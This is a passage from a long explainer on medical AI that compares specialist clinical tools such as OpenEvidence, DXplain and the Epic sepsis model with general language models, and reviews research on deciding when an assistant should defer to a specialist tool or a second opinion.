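OpenEvidence also alleges a conflict of interest. It says that the authors asked for API access to power an in-house medical AI, that it refused because this would be a competing product, and that the paper then "coincidentally appeared". *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. The charge deserves some attention because the paper recommends that hospitals develop models on their own data. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stands by its results and disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and the journal require.

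If true, the allegation would give the authors a motive for bias, but it wouldn't show which answers were better. A biased team could most easily have skewed the third stage through its choice of questions. The authors published their scoring guide and some sample questions, but not all 100, so outsiders can't check the selection. The blinding was also imperfect, because the authors deliberately kept the length and layout of each system's answers. A clinician who used OpenEvidence every day might have recognised its answers.

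UpToDate objected, correctly, that the study had no rigorous clinical reference standard. The clinicians scored answers by their own judgment, and nobody established the right answers beforehand. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, still thought the third stage was the most compelling part. Ghassemi added that overall ratings tend to favour general models because they write more fluently.

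### The result that favoured OpenEvidence

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers and proposed a new comparison, according to Palmer. Less than two weeks later, the researchers had a preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

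The study used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June, which a language model lightly reworded to protect privacy. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side in identical formatting and chose the better one on five measures, with ties allowed. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons. The main statistic was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness, by 26 to 39 points.

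Neither having an OpenEvidence account nor answer length fully explains this lead. Physicians without an account also preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 among account holders. Length mattered a lot for GPT-5.5, whose answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. Its accuracy score was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. But OpenEvidence led by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter.

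Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. "Accuracy" here means which answer a physician believed was more accurate, and the median physician submitted all five ratings within 127 seconds. That is enough time to notice a familiar mistake but not to check a claim against the literature. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey, so those who took part may differ from those who didn't.

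OpenEvidence also supplied the study's questions, helped write the plan for collecting data, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors works for the company. They fixed the statistical plan in advance, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and released every question, answer and rating. These steps protect well against a biased analysis, but not against a favourable choice of questions. Physicians who use OpenEvidence have presumably learned what it does well, just as NYU's clinicians had learned what to ask GPT. Each study took its real questions from users of one of the competitors, and that competitor's side won.

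### Why the two results differ

Both groups also used HealthBench, so the source of the questions can't fully explain why their results differ. Vishwanath and colleagues found OpenEvidence more than 14 points behind every general model on it. Feng and colleagues asked physicians to compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions and found OpenEvidence ahead by 14.1 points on accuracy. Newer general models can't explain the reversal either, because they should have made it harder for OpenEvidence to come out ahead, and both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro.

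That leaves at least three possible causes. OpenEvidence may have improved between September 2025 and June 2026. The API may have given better answers than the web page. Physicians choosing between two answers may use different criteria from language models working through a checklist. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer Health, suspects that models used as graders score answers higher when they resemble their own. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving the same comparisons to the three general models. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy. But the model judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so self-preference probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

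Oermann's own explanation, in Palmer's article, is that NYU clinicians asked GPT short questions, while the questions put to OpenEvidence were far longer. That may be true on average, but the 20 sample questions Feng and colleagues print are nearly all one sentence long. One is how large a lung nodule must be to count as a mass.

A builder shouldn't generalize from either result to all specialist tools. Both measured how much clinicians liked the answers, and a test that counts dangerous recommendations can rank the same systems differently. Wu and colleagues found that clinical tools made fewer severe errors than general models. Both results are also dated. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's new Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA in September. That is higher than every MedQA score in the June study, though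 by Nadler's own argument a public multiple-choice test is weak evidence about which tool to trust.

Rodman says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for tricky cases that need a second opinion. This is only one doctor's practice, but it suggests comparing the systems separately for each kind of question.

### An older specialist that won

DXplain is a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital has run since 1984. It uses a large database of clinical information, and no language model, to produce a ranked list of possible diagnoses. UCSF CODEX's *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* describes a study, published in May 2025, in which DXplain's developers compared it with versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 36 difficult, unpublished cases. They checked whether the right diagnosis appeared among each system's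 top 25.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Traditional AI better at diagnosis* reports that, with laboratory results included, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 72% of cases, ChatGPT in 64% and Gemini in 58%. Without them, the figures were 56%, 42% and 39%. The set was small, so DXplain's lead over ChatGPT was only three cases (26 to 23) with laboratory results and five without. Both chatbots are now several generations old, so these figures don't show how current models would perform. They do show that a program from the 1980s could still compete with general models in 2025 on cases those models could not have memorised. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative AI* says DXplain's developers see pairing it with a language model as the best way forward.

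More recent tests of general models don't settle whether DXplain would still win. Researchers tested 21 chatbots, including GPT-5, in a 2026 study, according to TechTarget. Every one failed more than 80% of the questions that asked for a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models LLMs performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*). These results aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's 64% on the DXplain cases because the scoring was much stricter. The researchers counted any answer that wasn't fully correct as a failure, while in the DXplain study a program got credit if the right diagnosis was anywhere in its list of 25. The 2026 study also had no specialist program for comparison.

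### What specialisation can supply

A specialist tool is worth consulting when it has something the generalist lacks. It might have any of four main advantages, and general models have been catching up on some of them.

Exact computation is the simplest advantage a specialist tool can have, because a language model doing arithmetic in prose can make mistakes. This advantage has shrunk because current assistants can write and run code, but a good medical calculator still supplies the right formula. In 2021, US kidney specialists adopted a new equation for estimating kidney function that dropped an adjustment for race. A model that uses the older equation will give the wrong estimate even if its arithmetic is correct.

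A tool may also hold data that the generalist can't see, such as a hospital's records or a licensed drug-interaction database. Pharmacists maintain these databases pair by pair, so the databases cover thousands of combinations that rarely appear in ordinary text. A database could add a great deal for two rarely prescribed drugs, though it adds little for a pair as well known as clarithromycin and simvastatin, the example from the first section. Databases differ in which pairs they list and how severe they rate each interaction, so a builder should test the particular database the assistant will use.

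Reference tools used to have the clear advantage of more recent information. Both June studies gave the general models web search, so they were really comparing a curated library with the open web. A curated library should still do better where old and new guidance are both online and only an editor has marked which is current.

The fourth possibility is validation on a defined population, where narrow imaging systems can have by far the best evidence. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard mammogram screening or to screening assisted by an AI system built for mammograms. In standard screening, two radiologists usually read each scan. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. False alarms were about as common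 in both groups. The trial didn't include a general assistant, so it can't show that the narrow system is better than one. But a builder can learn from it how the narrow system performs, on whom, and with what kind of supervision. The general assistants in Sharma and colleagues' test, which all missed the same hip fracture, have no comparable record.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins, which is usually a job for specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the example supports consulting a specialist more than replacing one. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported in September 2026 that Google DeepMind's specialised weather model had predicted storm paths better that season than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.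 The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. Forecasters can keep checking which system to trust because they find out within days whether a forecast was right, whereas doctors often wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

### How a specialist fails

Reference assistants are weakest at retrieval. They can fetch a passage about the wrong drug, the wrong age group or an earlier edition of a guideline, and then summarise it accurately. The mistake is harder to notice because the answer cites a real source. Outdated content is just as hard to notice. For example, a hospital calculator that still uses the pre-2021 kidney equation will not show that it is out of date.

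The Epic sepsis model is an instructive failure because hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before outsiders published a thorough test. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's model computes a risk score from each patient's electronic record every few minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

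Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would get 0.5. The figure at Michigan was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. It still raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right.

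Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whom clinicians had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics. This is the closest figure to a count of the errors it could have helped correct. Most of the other patients it caught were already getting treatment. A specialist tool adds little if it mainly confirms what the first opinion got right, even when its measured accuracy is high.

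Part of the problem was that the model used clinicians' own actions as clues. An order for antibiotics, for example, raised the score, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024) returned to the Michigan data to measure how much the timing of predictions mattered. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but fell to 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The same model can therefore look good or poor depending on which predictions evaluators count, and only the earlier ones would help a patient.

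Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022. The second version relies less on antibiotic orders, uses a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and can be trained on a hospital's own patients. These changes address the main criticisms. But local training may make the model behave differently at different hospitals, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about another than it would be for a fixed product, and each hospital needs to run its own test.

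### A short test protocol

A builder can run a useful comparison with a few hundred cases and a small panel of clinicians. Both systems should get the same unpublished cases, scored by severity, and the builder should repeat the test whenever either system changes.

1. **Choose cases from the assistant's own users.** Questions from the specialist's users will probably favour the specialist, and a set made up of diagnostic puzzles will test something people seldom ask. Diagnosis accounted for only 13.9% of the queries in Harvard Medical School's study of OpenEvidence, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty. Some random questions should go in alongside the hard ones, or the test will miss errors that nobody suspected.

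2. **Keep the cases private.** Feng and colleagues' 620 questions are now public, so they can no longer serve as an unseen test. Wu and colleagues published some of their cases and held others back, then deliberately trained two models on the public ones. Both models became nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones. A builder can look for the same pattern by adding some new cases each time and comparing scores on old and new.

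3. **Match the conditions of use.** Both systems should get the same facts on the same day, through the connection that the finished product will use. If the assistant will pass the specialist a summary of the conversation, the test should use that summary, since a detail lost there can spoil a good tool's answer.

4. **Write down the right answer first.** At least two clinicians should agree on it before seeing either system's output, and should note what would happen to a patient who followed a wrong answer or never heard an important warning. Suppose the specialist makes 12 minor errors while the generalist makes six minor and two severe ones. The generalist has fewer errors, 8 against 12. If a severe error counts as ten minor ones, it scores 26 and the specialist 12, and the ranking reverses. The weight of ten is a judgment, so the builder should settle it before seeing the results.

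5. **Count wins in both directions.** The totals matter less than the number of cases that only the specialist got right and the number that only the generalist did. If the earlier example held over 200 questions, these would be 20 and 10, a gap that two equally good systems would produce by chance about one time in ten. Severe errors need a larger sample: about 300 cases without a single one are needed to be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 1%. Refusals belong in a separate count, because the assistant can do something else when a tool declines.

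6. **Break the results down by type of question.** The specialist may win on doses and lose on diagnosis, in which case the assistant should consult it on doses. With only 20 or 30 questions of each type, a small lead means little, and it is better to collect more cases than to write a rule around it.

7. **Repeat the test at each release.** A new general model can erase a specialist's lead, and an update to the specialist can restore it. Some tools change without notice. Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence they tested only by its date, 15 June 2026, because it had no version number. For a tool like that, the builder should rerun a small fixed set of cases every month and the full test whenever the answers shift.

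## Deciding which questions to send to the specialist

A comparison of two systems shows which one does better on each kind of question, but the assistant still has to decide whether to call the specialist about a particular message. It should do so when the harm it expects to avoid through repairs is greater than the harm it expects from flips plus the downsides of the call, which are delay, expense and loss of privacy. For example, a call may send someone's medication list to another company.

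If *r* is the chance of a repair, *f* the chance of a harmful flip, *H* the harm of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of a call, the assistant should consult when

*rH* > *fH* + *c*

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions and adopts whatever answer the specialist returns. The specialist would correct 10 of the assistant's wrong answers and replace 5 of its right answers with wrong ones. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 100, and each call to the specialist carries a penalty of 2.

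| What the assistant sends | Calls | Repairs | Flips | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 10 | 5 | 3.0 |
| The 30 it is least confident about | 30 | 8 | 2 | 5.4 |
| A random 30 | 30 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Only the 10 that need repair | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.8 |

Sending every question avoids 1,000 in harm, causes 500 and costs 200 in calls, for a gain of 300, or 3 per question. Sending only the 30 questions the assistant is least confident about gains more if they include 8 of the 10 repairs and only 2 of the 5 flips. The other 70 are not worth sending, because the benefit of two repairs is smaller than the harm from three flips plus the cost of 70 calls. Sending 30 random questions costs the same in calls as sending the 30 least confident, but gains a sixth as much. The specialist is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the gate, which picks the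 questions to send.

For any kind of question, the rate of repairs minus the rate of flips equals the specialist's accuracy minus the assistant's. So at these costs, a call is worth making if the specialist is more than two percentage points more accurate than the assistant on that kind of question. A good gate therefore has to estimate both accuracies. Many gates estimate only the assistant's, and their builders hope that the specialist does better wherever the assistant does badly.

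### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The theory began with machines that read printed characters. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should refuse to name a character and leave it to someone else. If a mistake is five times as bad as a refusal, the machine should refuse whenever its best guess has less than an 80% chance of being right. Chow's rule only works if the machine's probabilities are well calibrated. It also treats every refusal as equally bad, which assumes that whoever takes over is equally good at every case.

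Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, drop that assumption. They imagine a melanoma-detection model that is poor at spotting the rare kind without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. It should also send the doctor cases where its confidence is fairly high if the doctor's is higher still.

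Madras and colleagues' method, learning to defer, trains the model on the errors of the whole system. Training penalizes the model for its own error when it answers and for the doctor's error when it passes. They prove that the older approach, which sets a fixed penalty for passing, is the special case in which the doctor does equally well on every case. They tested the method on simulated decision-makers, some biased or inconsistent, because data on real decisions were hard to get. The combined systems became more accurate and less biased, partly because the model could learn to keep cases on which the decision-maker was unfair to a group.

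Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treated "defer" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses. They proved that, with enough data, their training method finds the best rule, which is to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the model. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) then showed that the method's estimates of how often the expert is right are poorly calibrated, which matters to anyone using them in a cost calculation.

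### CoDoC and what came after it

Learning to defer normally means training the diagnostic model itself, which a hospital can't do with a licensed product. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with CoDoC, a small add-on that leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged. CoDoC learns from past cases, using only the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true result from a biopsy or laboratory test. For each score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right, and it defers to the clinicians in the range of scores where they are. It smooths these estimates so that a few unusual cases can't determine when it defers, which helped most when there were few past cases.

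The largest test used past records of 25,856 women screened for breast cancer in England, 414 of whom had cancer. Two people usually read each scan there, and sometimes a third makes the final decision. When CoDoC chose between the AI and that procedure, sensitivity was about the same (68.3% against 67.6%) and specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%. Human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, but these specificities imply about 20%.

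CoDoC also did well with another developer's AI on scans from New York. Its specificity was 90.9%, against 84.5% for the radiologists, at the same sensitivity of 96.7%. The test set held only about 30 cancers, though, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means detecting 29 out of 30.

The tuberculosis results are more instructive for a builder. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays, using records of 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms for three of the systems but did nothing useful for the two most accurate. To find out why, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then it barely improved on the two strongest systems. The radiologists presumably still got some cases right that the AI got wrong, but the AI's confidence didn't show which ones. A builder can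 run the same check before building a gate. If even the best threshold chosen with hindsight doesn't help, the gate needs a different signal rather than more tuning.

All of these results come from old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. Radiologists who know they are seeing only the cases the AI found hard might read them differently. A later paper, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, describes a similar arrangement for staging liver scarring, which cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring, and a gate can use that kind of difference to decide which cases to send to a radiologist.

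*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applied confidence-based deferral to language models that act step by step. A small model does household tasks in a text-based game, and a large model takes over any step where the small one gives low probabilities to the words of its chosen action. When the large model handled about 15% of steps, the pair succeeded as often as the large model alone. For one pair of models, a full run cost $15.39, compared with $52.44 for the large model alone.

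The confidence signal identified bad steps only moderately well, with an area under the curve of about 0.7. In a second game, set in a grid of rooms, the small model succeeded in 85.5% of episodes. Handing random steps to GPT-5.2 raised this to 93%, and handing over the uncertain ones raised it to 95%. Random handoffs gave most of the gain, probably because the large model rarely spoiled a good step. A random gate does far worse in the worked example, where flips are half as common as repairs.

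Another problem was that the small model's uncertainty in the household game tended to rise after an episode had already gone wrong. Similarly, an assistant might give bad advice in its first message but not lose confidence until its fifth.

### What a tool call does to a language model's answer

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, counted something close to repairs and flips in language models. They ran seven models on the same questions three times, first without a tool, then with a compulsory tool call, and then with the choice left to the model. In one task, the models described 500 people, places and things from real chats, with web search as the tool. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, searching improved 154 of the 350 weaker answers and worsened 48 of the 150 good ones.

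The average scores for factual accuracy show how much depends on the gate:

| | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the questions and did no better than if it had never searched. Choosing perfectly when to search would have gained nine points. No real method of choosing could gain all nine, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from one run to the next, and choosing in hindsight benefits from every lucky run. A stronger model doesn't automatically make better decisions about when to search. GPT-OSS-120B gained 11 points from its own choices, though it would have gained 15 by searching every time.

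Wu and colleagues distinguish between need (whether the model would do badly alone) and utility (whether the tool would improve the answer), which correspond roughly to the two accuracies in the worked example. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict each from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a message. Need was fairly predictable, but utility was much harder to predict because it also depends on what the tool will answer and whether the model will use that answer well.

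A gate that predicts only whether the model needs help can therefore lower the score. On word problems with large numbers, a Mistral model used the calculator 5% of the time and scored 0.51. When the need classifier raised calculator use to 43%, the score fell to 0.43. The model probably needed help with many of those problems, but it couldn't turn them into the right calculation.

### The gap between recognising a need and acting on it

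Models often make the wrong choice about whether to use a tool, even though their hidden states seem to reveal when they need one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using When2Tool, a set of tasks that range from naming the capital of France to giving the date of an invented event. They made six open models answer without tools, and labelled each task a model failed as one that needed a tool. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict those labels from the model's hidden states just before it began to reply. The probe's area under the curve was between 0.89 and 0.96, and it did better than the models did when they reasoned in writing about whether to use a tool.

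The researchers then used the probe to guide the model's tool use. Depending on the probe's prediction, they started the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question" and let the model continue. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked for the point where a model's signal that it needs a tool gets lost. They trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both often worked well. But at the last step before the reply, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated patterns, so the signal for need had little influence on the decision to call. In the two models they traced most closely, the first probe had correctly predicted the need in most of the cases where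 the model made the wrong decision. The paper calls this the knowing-doing gap, though "knowing" may overstate it, since a probe trained on the right answers can find information that the model never uses.

Forcing the model to follow the probe closed much of the gap. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, the share of wrong decisions fell from 42% to 9% on arithmetic and from 30% to 20% on factual questions. The smaller improvement on facts is a reason for caution in medical uses. Unlike a long sum, an obscure factual question can look easy. The earlier question about clarithromycin, for example, is worded the same whether or not the man takes simvastatin.

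These methods also need access to a model's hidden states. A company that runs an open model has that access, but a builder who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through an API doesn't. That builder has to rely on cruder signals, such as the subject of the question or whether the model gives the same answer when asked several times.

### Training the choice into the model

A developer can also train the model to judge better when to consult a tool. The usual method rewards a whole attempt when the final answer is right, so a pointless search gets the same reward as a useful one. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) describes CARL, a method that rewards each step separately. A component called the critic, trained on the model's past attempts, estimates the chance that the current attempt will end in a right answer. The reward for each step is the change in that estimate. Suppose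 the estimate is 0.3 before a search, 0.8 once the results arrive and 0.5 after the model copies down the wrong date. The reward is +0.5 for the search and −0.3 for the copying. A search for something the model would have got right anyway hardly changes the estimate, so it gets almost no reward.

CARL reduced both kinds of error. The CARL-trained model used a tool on 38.6% of the questions that the base model could answer alone, against 82.6% for the best earlier method. On questions that the base model couldn't answer alone, it used one 97.8% of the time, up from 95.4%. It was more accurate on the first group of questions (87% against 77%), which suggests that some of the needless searches had led to wrong answers.

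Which questions a gate learns to send to the specialist depends on how its training labels define "could answer alone." Kumar and colleagues put a question in that group if the model got it right at least once in five tries. Cheng and colleagues were stricter, and said a model needed a tool if it failed even once in ten. The lenient definition is fine for trivia, but a model that gets a drug dose right one time in five needs help, and a gate trained on lenient labels will learn not to send those questions to the specialist.

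Improving the tool may also help more than improving how the assistant decides when to use it. On the hardest set of questions, CARL raised accuracy from 22.1% to 30.4%. Replacing the basic search engine with a commercial one raised it further, to 45%.

### Checking that the tool fits the question

A model can be right that it needs help and still call a tool that can't provide it. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang et al., 2026) describes a small Google model that had to find the area of a triangle with only a body-mass-index calculator available. It called the calculator and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. Its uncertainty wasn't high enough to stop the call. A medical assistant could make a similar mistake by entering a six-year-old's details into a kidney-function formula meant for adults.

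T-Lens checks a tool call after the model proposes it and before the software runs it. It combines two measures of uncertainty, one from the model's hidden states and one from the probabilities of the words it produces, with a measure of whether the tool fits. For the measure of fit, the researchers found the direction in the hidden states that separates words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable" from their opposites, so they didn't need labelled examples of bad calls.

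In their main test, Malagnino and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it blocked 5% of the calls the model needed. T-Lens blocked 52% of the calls for which no tool fitted, while word probabilities alone blocked 35%. T-Lens was right 76% of the time when poor fit was among its reasons for blocking a call, but only 51% of the time when it relied instead on general doubt, conflicting evidence or word probabilities.

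Thresholds set on questions written by experts worked badly on requests from real users, where T-Lens blocked 18.8% of needed calls instead of 5%. Each of those becomes a missed consultation if the assistant falls back on its own answer. When a call is blocked, it would be safer for the assistant to try another tool, ask the user a question or admit that no suitable tool is available. T-Lens also can't help when the model fails to propose a needed call, because it only examines calls that the model has proposed.

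### Needless calls and missed consultations

Researchers often report a single figure for wrong decisions about tools, or just count calls. Neither measure separates needless calls from missed repairs, which do very different amounts of harm. In the worked example, a needless call that leaves the answer unchanged has a penalty of 2, while a missed repair has a penalty of 100.

The table uses data from Cheng and colleagues to show separately how often four small models skipped a tool they needed and how often they called one they didn't need.

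| | Arithmetic: missed | Arithmetic: needless | Facts: missed | Facts: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 45% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 15% | 60% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 14% | 57% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 31% | 74% | 17% |

On factual questions, every model skipped the search more than half the time when it needed one. The strict definition of need inflates these figures somewhat, and larger models may do better. The pattern is easy to miss in the overall error rates for factual questions, which are similar for all four models, at 31% to 42%. Qwen3-8B also erred in opposite directions on different subjects, using tools too often for arithmetic and too rarely for factual questions. A builder who saw only its arithmetic results would tell it to use tools less, which would make its factual answers worse.

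Sun and colleagues tested that kind of instruction by telling models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. The models made fewer calls on both easy and hard tasks, and accuracy fell by 6 points on the easy tasks and 11 on the hard ones. The models skipped fewer calls on the hard tasks, so the loss in accuracy per skipped call was nearly three times as large. When the researchers asked the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool, accuracy on hard tasks fell by 29 points. Some of that loss occurred because models wrote that they would use a tool but never produced a working call.

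A benchmark that rewards fewer calls can hide an increase in dangerous errors, because dangerous questions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are dangerous ones that the assistant will get wrong unless it consults the specialist. One version of the assistant makes 300 calls and fails to consult on 2 of the 20. A new version makes 150 calls and fails to consult on 8, four times as many. If nothing else changes, accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points while the number of calls halves, which looks like a clear improvement on a chart of accuracy against number of calls.

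The pressure to limit calls comes mostly from the cost of running large systems, and it makes little sense for medical questions. GPT-5.5's web searches in *To Call or Not to Call* cost at most $5.80 for all 500 questions. A builder should report missed consultations as a share of the questions that needed one, weighted by severity, and report needless calls separately. If there has to be a target for reducing calls, it should apply only to versions with no increase in missed consultations on dangerous questions.

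### When a fixed rule should override confidence

Any rule that uses the model's confidence to decide which questions to send to the specialist will miss those on which the model is confident and wrong. This is acceptable for most subjects, but not when errors are rare and severe, because the few missed questions may then account for most of the harm.

In the worked example, the gate doesn't send the specialist 70 questions that the assistant answered confidently, including two whose answers the specialist would have corrected. Suppose one of those two mistakes costs 1,000 instead of 100 and is among five questions about starting a new medicine. A fixed rule that sends all five costs 10 in calls and avoids 1,000 in harm. Even if the specialist changes one of the other four answers from right to wrong, the rule gains 890, which raises the total gain from 5.4 to 14.3 per question. The gate's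 ranking of questions by confidence is no worse than before, but it doesn't account for the cost of a mistake.

Better calibration can't solve this for the most severe errors. Suppose a mistake counts as 10,000 units of harm and a call to the specialist counts as 2. The call is then worthwhile if the specialist corrects wrong answers more often than it spoils right ones, by at least 1 question in 5,000. To be reasonably sure that the assistant's own error rate is below that, a builder would need about 15,000 checked questions of that type with no errors. Hardly any builder will have that many for one group of dangerous drugs.

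A gate also can't detect some confident errors. If a drug's label changed after the model was trained, a probe may not distinguish the outdated advice from any other well-known fact. Only a rule that requires fetching the current label every time will reliably catch the error.

The evidence for such rules is indirect. Cheng and colleagues found that models often failed to call a tool, or called one needlessly, even when the probe's signal was strong. A rule that runs in ordinary software outside the model avoids this problem because it makes the call regardless of what the model would have chosen.

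The subject of the question should determine whether the assistant consults the specialist tool, and the rule should be broad. A rule that covers any message about starting, stopping or combining medicines would catch the man's question about clarithromycin, but it would also cause many needless calls. These are less of a burden than the needless warnings that hospital software shows to doctors, since no one has to read them, although each call still brings a small risk of a flip. The rule only ensures that the assistant consults the tool, so the assistant must still judge the answer. In an emergency, delay is dangerous, so the assistant should send the person to help before calling any tool.

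The rules will miss some questions that should go to the specialist, just as the French pathologists didn't ask for help with every tumour they had got wrong. A builder can look for these by also sending the specialist a random 2% of the questions the assistant is confident about. In the worked example, that would cost about 0.05 per question.

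## Settling a disagreement: the methods medicine uses

Once an assistant has called a specialist tool and got back an answer that differs from its own, something has to decide between the two. Hospitals have the same problem whenever two doctors disagree about a patient, and they have five common ways of dealing with it:

- The more senior or more specialised doctor's opinion stands. This only makes sense if that doctor is right more often on this kind of case.
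- The two doctors confer until they agree. The hope is that the better evidence wins, although the more confident doctor may win instead.
- A third doctor arbitrates, which helps if the third doctor makes different mistakes from the first two.
- A board drawn from several specialties decides. Each member needs to know something the others don't, and to speak up about it.
- Another test, or simply time, shows who was right. The patient has to be able to wait, and the test has to be more accurate than the opinions.

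### Taking the specialist's word

Referral hospitals mostly use the first method. When a patient arrives with scans from elsewhere, a hospital specialist reads them again, and doctors base treatment on the second reading.

Many studies of second opinions treat the second opinion as the truth because it came later or from a larger centre, so they count every disagreement as a corrected error. In the earlier example with 10 repairs and 5 harmful flips, a study that assumed the specialist was always right would report 15 repairs and no flips, three times the true net gain of 5.

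*Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* avoided this problem for some of its patients. At a hospital in Calgary, a radiologist who specialised in the head and neck re-read the scans of 94 people with known or suspected cancer. Thirty of them later had surgery, and the removed tissue showed how far the cancer had spread. The original report gave the right stage for 12 of the 30, and the second report for 28. The second opinion changed the stage for 17 patients and was right about 16 of them.

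These figures are enough to work out what happened to all 30 patients. There were 16 repairs and no harmful flips. The two reports were both right about 12 patients, gave the same wrong stage for one, and gave different wrong stages for another.

The specialist did very well, but the group was small and not typical, because the hospital usually treated some head and neck cancers without surgery. The second radiologist also sometimes had clinical information that the first had lacked, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Many of the original reports were incomplete rather than wrong. In 28 of the 36 cases where the second report changed the recommended treatment, the surgeon advising the study could not choose a treatment from the first report.

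The study's comparison of treatments is weaker. The surgeon's recommendation matched the treatment patients got in 18 of 30 cases when it was based on the second report, and in 10 of 30 when it was based on the first. But the hospital's doctors had the second report when they chose the treatment, so this measure favours that report. A builder can make the same mistake by scoring an assistant against the diagnosis of a doctor who had already seen the tool's answer.

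### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening provides the best evidence on how to settle disagreements. In many European programmes, two people read every mammogram, and each decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Cancer registries later show which women had cancer.

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scans of 401,682 women in England whose two readers couldn't see each other's decisions. The readers disagreed about 14,262 women, or 3.6%. The rate is this low only because most scans are easy to clear. Among the women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, the two disagreed about 53%.

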